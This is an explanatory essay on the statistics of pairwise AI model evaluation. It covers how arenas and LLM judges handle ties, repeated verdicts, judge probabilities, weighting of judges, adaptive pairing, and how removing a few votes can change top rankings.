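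The average gap between the two answers' ratings was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, so the pairwise format may have produced some of the winners. This is plausible where the verdicts were unstable, although the judges could declare a tie and so were not strictly forced to choose. The order of the answers also varied at random, so position bias caused some of the changes in verdict.

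A steady verdict may reflect a real difference between two answers even when their ratings are almost the same. The two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room on the scale to separate good answers from very good ones. Repeated ratings of the same answer also varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a judge would have to rate each answer about 77 times to establish a gap of 0.19.

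### Three reasons for a tie

A judge may fail to prefer either answer for different reasons, and each has a different remedy:

| State | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Both answers correctly name the capital of France | Nothing, since either answer will do |
| Inability to tell | The answers give different drug doses, and the voter can't check them | An expert judge or a reliable reference |
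| Conflict | One answer is more accurate and the other much clearer | Separate verdicts, or agreed weights for the criteria |

A single "tie" button merges all three. Arena's "both are bad" button separates out only the cases in which neither answer is good enough.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, formally distinguish indifference from conflict. In their model, a person has several priorities, and each one contributes evidence for one option or the other. Suppose accuracy contributes 0.05 in favour of the first answer and clarity contributes 0.04 in favour of the second. The net evidence is 0.01 and the total is 0.09, so there is little evidence either way and the person is indifferent. If the contributions are 0.50 and 0.49, the net evidence is still 0.01 but the total is 0.99, and the person is in conflict. Bradley–Terry uses only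 the net evidence, so it predicts the same nearly even split in both cases.

Flanigan and Si simulated people with known priorities who chose which of two candidates should receive a resource. A learning program estimated how much weight each person gave to five features of the candidates. When undecided people had to choose, they tossed a coin, followed their most important priority, or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The program assumed that everyone chose according to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and its errors in the weights were 14 to 24 percent of the maximum possible. Its decisions still lost only 0.5 to 2.6 percent of the available value on average, but 17 to 39 percent in the worst case.

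Letting people say they were undecided also sped up learning. In one setting with moderate indecision, the error in the weights after 100 questions, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.014 when the program used undecided answers, 0.34 when it discarded them, and 0.16 with forced choices that followed Bradley–Terry perfectly. An undecided answer shows that the competing priorities nearly balance, or that none of them matters much. Asking people to distinguish indifference from conflict barely sped up learning further, though a designer may still want to know where people are torn.

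These simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from random noise. Real people might press the button to avoid a hard choice, which would reduce its benefit. The program also chose each question for its expected usefulness, so a fixed questionnaire may benefit less from the button.

### Draws in arenas

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of real arena votes, seems to support the opposite advice. It covers three sets of votes, on text, search and images, in which 30 to 40 percent of the votes were draws. Rating systems normally treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good and move their scores closer together. Tang and colleagues predicted each result in order from the ratings at that point, then repeated the exercise without updating the ratings after draws.

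Ignoring draws when calculating ratings improved the predictions, even though the systems still had to predict draws. The average relative gain ranged from 0.5 percent for TrueSkill, a system from online gaming, to 3.0 percent for Elo, and was 1.1 percent for Bradley–Terry. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen votes didn't help. The gains were small in absolute terms. On the search data, for example, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9 to 45.0 percent.

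Draws depended more on the request than on the models' ratings. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label 3,000 requests for difficulty and objectivity, and draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest requests and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, except that draws were slightly rarer in the tenth of contests with the largest gaps.

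Bakshi and colleagues found that ties are more common between versions of the same model. Such versions often write similar answers, whereas different models may write quite different ones even when their scores are similar. A tie may therefore be better evidence that two answers are alike than that two models are equally capable.

The two studies reach different conclusions about discarding ties because their statistical models use different information. Flanigan and Si's program uses the features of both options, so it can work out what an undecided answer implies about the person's priorities. An ordinary rating system has no information about the request, so when two AI models tie because a question is easy, it wrongly attributes the tie to equal ability. An arena could keep its ties and avoid this error by including the difficulty of the request in its statistical model.

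A tie option is most useful when judges often have no preference and would otherwise choose out of habit. It is less useful if judges use it to avoid difficult cases. Xu and colleagues found that allowing ties worsened their judge's position bias and cycles. Evaluators should therefore test the option with their own judge and publish the share of ties along with the scores.

### Asking the same judge again

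Repeating a comparison shows how stable a verdict is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts 86.6 percent of the time. A majority of three matched it about 90 percent of the time, and a majority of 11 about 95 percent. On the 15 least stable tasks, reaching 90 percent agreement took 15 repetitions.

To rank models, however, it is usually better to spend the same budget on new questions. Suppose a judge picks model A's answer 86 percent of the time on half of the questions and 14 percent of the time on the other half. The evaluator can afford 400 verdicts:

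| Use of 400 verdicts | Standard error of A's win rate |
|---|---|
| 400 questions, once each | 2.5 percentage points |
| 100 questions, four times each | 4.0 percentage points |
| 8 questions, 50 times each | 12.8 percentage points |

Repeating a judgment averages out the judge's randomness but not the differences between questions. Repetition is more useful when individual verdicts matter, for example when a developer uses them as training data.

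Stable verdicts can also be wrong. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, estimates a judge's error rate without an answer key by swapping the order of the texts. If each verdict is wrong with probability e, independently of the other, the two verdicts conflict with probability 2e(1 − e). A conflict rate of 18 percent then implies an error rate of 10 percent. But a judge that prefers longer texts can make the same error in both orders, so the errors aren't independent and the method underestimates the error rate.

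### Using the judge's probabilities

A majority vote also discards information. A judge that prefers an answer 60 percent of the time will produce a majority for it in about 75 percent of sets of 11 verdicts, and each majority looks like a full win, so recording the 60 percent is more accurate. Information can also be lost through the judge's temperature setting, which controls the randomness of its output. In the experiment with the two GPT judges, setting the temperature to zero cut the average share of deviating verdicts to 2.8 and 7.9 percent. But if a judge always gives its most likely verdict, the verdicts don't show how close the decision was.

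When the judge is a language model, an evaluator can often read its preference from the probabilities of the possible verdicts, as AlpacaEval does. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the probability-weighted average verdict with the most likely one. They used GPT-4o and three smaller models as judges, on two benchmarks with human preferences. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

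Much of the advantage of average ratings came from breaking ties. When the judges rated answers separately from 1 to 9, GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied in 17 percent of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B's in 35 percent. In those tied pairs, the average ratings identified the better answer about 70 percent of the time.

Reasoning before the verdict can remove this advantage. When GPT-4o reasoned before choosing between two answers, the spread of its probabilities fell from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues attribute such narrowing to the judge committing to one line of reasoning. Another run might reach the opposite verdict, so several complete runs show a reasoning judge's uncertainty better than the final probabilities of one run. However, some of the smaller judges became much worse at choosing between answers when they skipped the reasoning.

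### Giving judges different weights

In item response theory, a question's discrimination is how sharply it separates people with slightly different trait levels. The loadings in Thurstonian models play this role. The closest counterpart in AI evaluation is a model that estimates the discrimination of each judge:

log-odds that 1 beats 2, according to judge k = γₖ(s₁ − s₂)

The judge takes the place of the questionnaire item, and the AI models take the place of the respondents. If the score gap is 0.5, a judge with a γ of 2 picks the better model 73 percent of the time, and one with a γ of 0.5 does so 56 percent of the time. The information in a verdict is γ²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the better model, so one verdict from the sharper judge gives about as much information as 13 from the other. The software estimates the scores and the γ values together, without an answer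 key.

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* applied this model to verdicts from ten AI judges on 20 early Chatbot Arena models. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.9955 with the human ranking, compared with 0.9699 when all judges counted equally. In simulations, equal weighting also produced confidence intervals that missed the true scores too often. More data made this worse, because the intervals shrank while the estimates stayed biased.

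The paper also reports that weighting made the average interval 5.4 percent narrower on the Arena data and 13.5 percent narrower on a new data set. The Arena comparison is misleading because the two methods use different units. The weighted scores span about 1.3 and the unweighted ones about 1.9, so the weighted intervals are about 39 percent wider relative to the spread of scores. Weighting also moves GPT-4 from third place to first, which the paper presents as a correction, but GPT-4 is effectively tied with Claude-v1, since it leads by only 0.003 and its score has an interval about 0.4 wide.

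In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a similar model with eight small open judges on summaries and chat replies. Averaged over four criteria, weighting the judges raised the correlation with human scores from 0.494 to 0.505 for summaries and from 0.585 to 0.598 for replies. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504 for summaries, so weighting did about as well as picking the best judge. That is still useful because an evaluator without human scores wouldn't know which judge was best.

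A judge's estimated discrimination correlated at 0.90 and 0.93 with how well it avoided cycles, and at 0.72 and 0.67 with its agreement with people. The model therefore gives weight to consistency more directly than to accuracy. If seven of eight judges consistently prefer longer answers and the eighth considers only accuracy, the scores will mostly measure length and the eighth judge will get a low weight. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that better agreement doesn't mean shared biases are gone.

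Questionnaires have the same weakness. If most items measure the wrong trait, the few that measure the right one appear to discriminate poorly. Evaluators can check the weights against a small set of human verdicts, or against pairs in which one answer is only a padded copy of the other.

### Choosing pairs as the results come in

Close contests give the most information, so an evaluator can collect fewer votes by pairing options with similar current scores. Education researchers call this adaptive comparative judgment. Tom Bramley warned in *Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015) that this method can inflate the reported reliability of essay scores, even when the judgments are random. Bramley and Sylvia Vitello repeated the warning in 2019.

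The usual reliability figure is the share of the variance in estimated scores that measurement error does not explain. Suppose 100 essays are equally good and coin tosses decide the first round. If winners then meet only winners and losers meet only losers, no later judgment compares the two groups, so first-round luck keeps their scores far apart. The even contests that follow also make each essay's standard error look small if the software treats its opponents' scores as known. The wide spread and small errors together make the reliability figure misleadingly high.

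Large arenas are less vulnerable. Chatbot Arena's designers proposed sampling the pairs that would most reduce uncertainty, which are not always models with similar scores. A model also gets thousands of votes against many opponents, whereas an essay may get only about ten. The warning applies more to short tournaments, such as Xu and colleagues' five-match method for placing a new model. Each match covers many instructions, which reduces the role of luck but doesn't remove it.

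An evaluator can test any adaptive rule by replacing every verdict with a coin toss and running the whole procedure again. If the software still reports reliable differences between the models, the rule is producing them. The evaluator can also run the procedure separately with two groups of judges and correlate the scores.

### When a few votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2026), Jenny Huang, Tamara Broderick and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would most affect a ranking. On Chatbot Arena data, removing 0.003 percent of the votes changed which model ranked first.

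Removing a few votes can change which model ranks first when the leaders are almost tied. If a model has 10,000 votes in even contests, removing one of its wins lowers its score by about 0.035 Elo points. Removing three wins can erase a lead of 0.1 points, but erasing a seven-point lead would require removing about 200. Surprising results have more influence. A loss to an opponent that the model should beat 90 percent of the time moves its score 1.8 times as far as a loss in an even contest.

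The result doesn't mean that rankings are generally this fragile, because votes lost at random would rarely include exactly the ones needed to change the order. It matters more for manipulation, since somebody who wants to swap two nearly tied models needs only a few well-placed votes.
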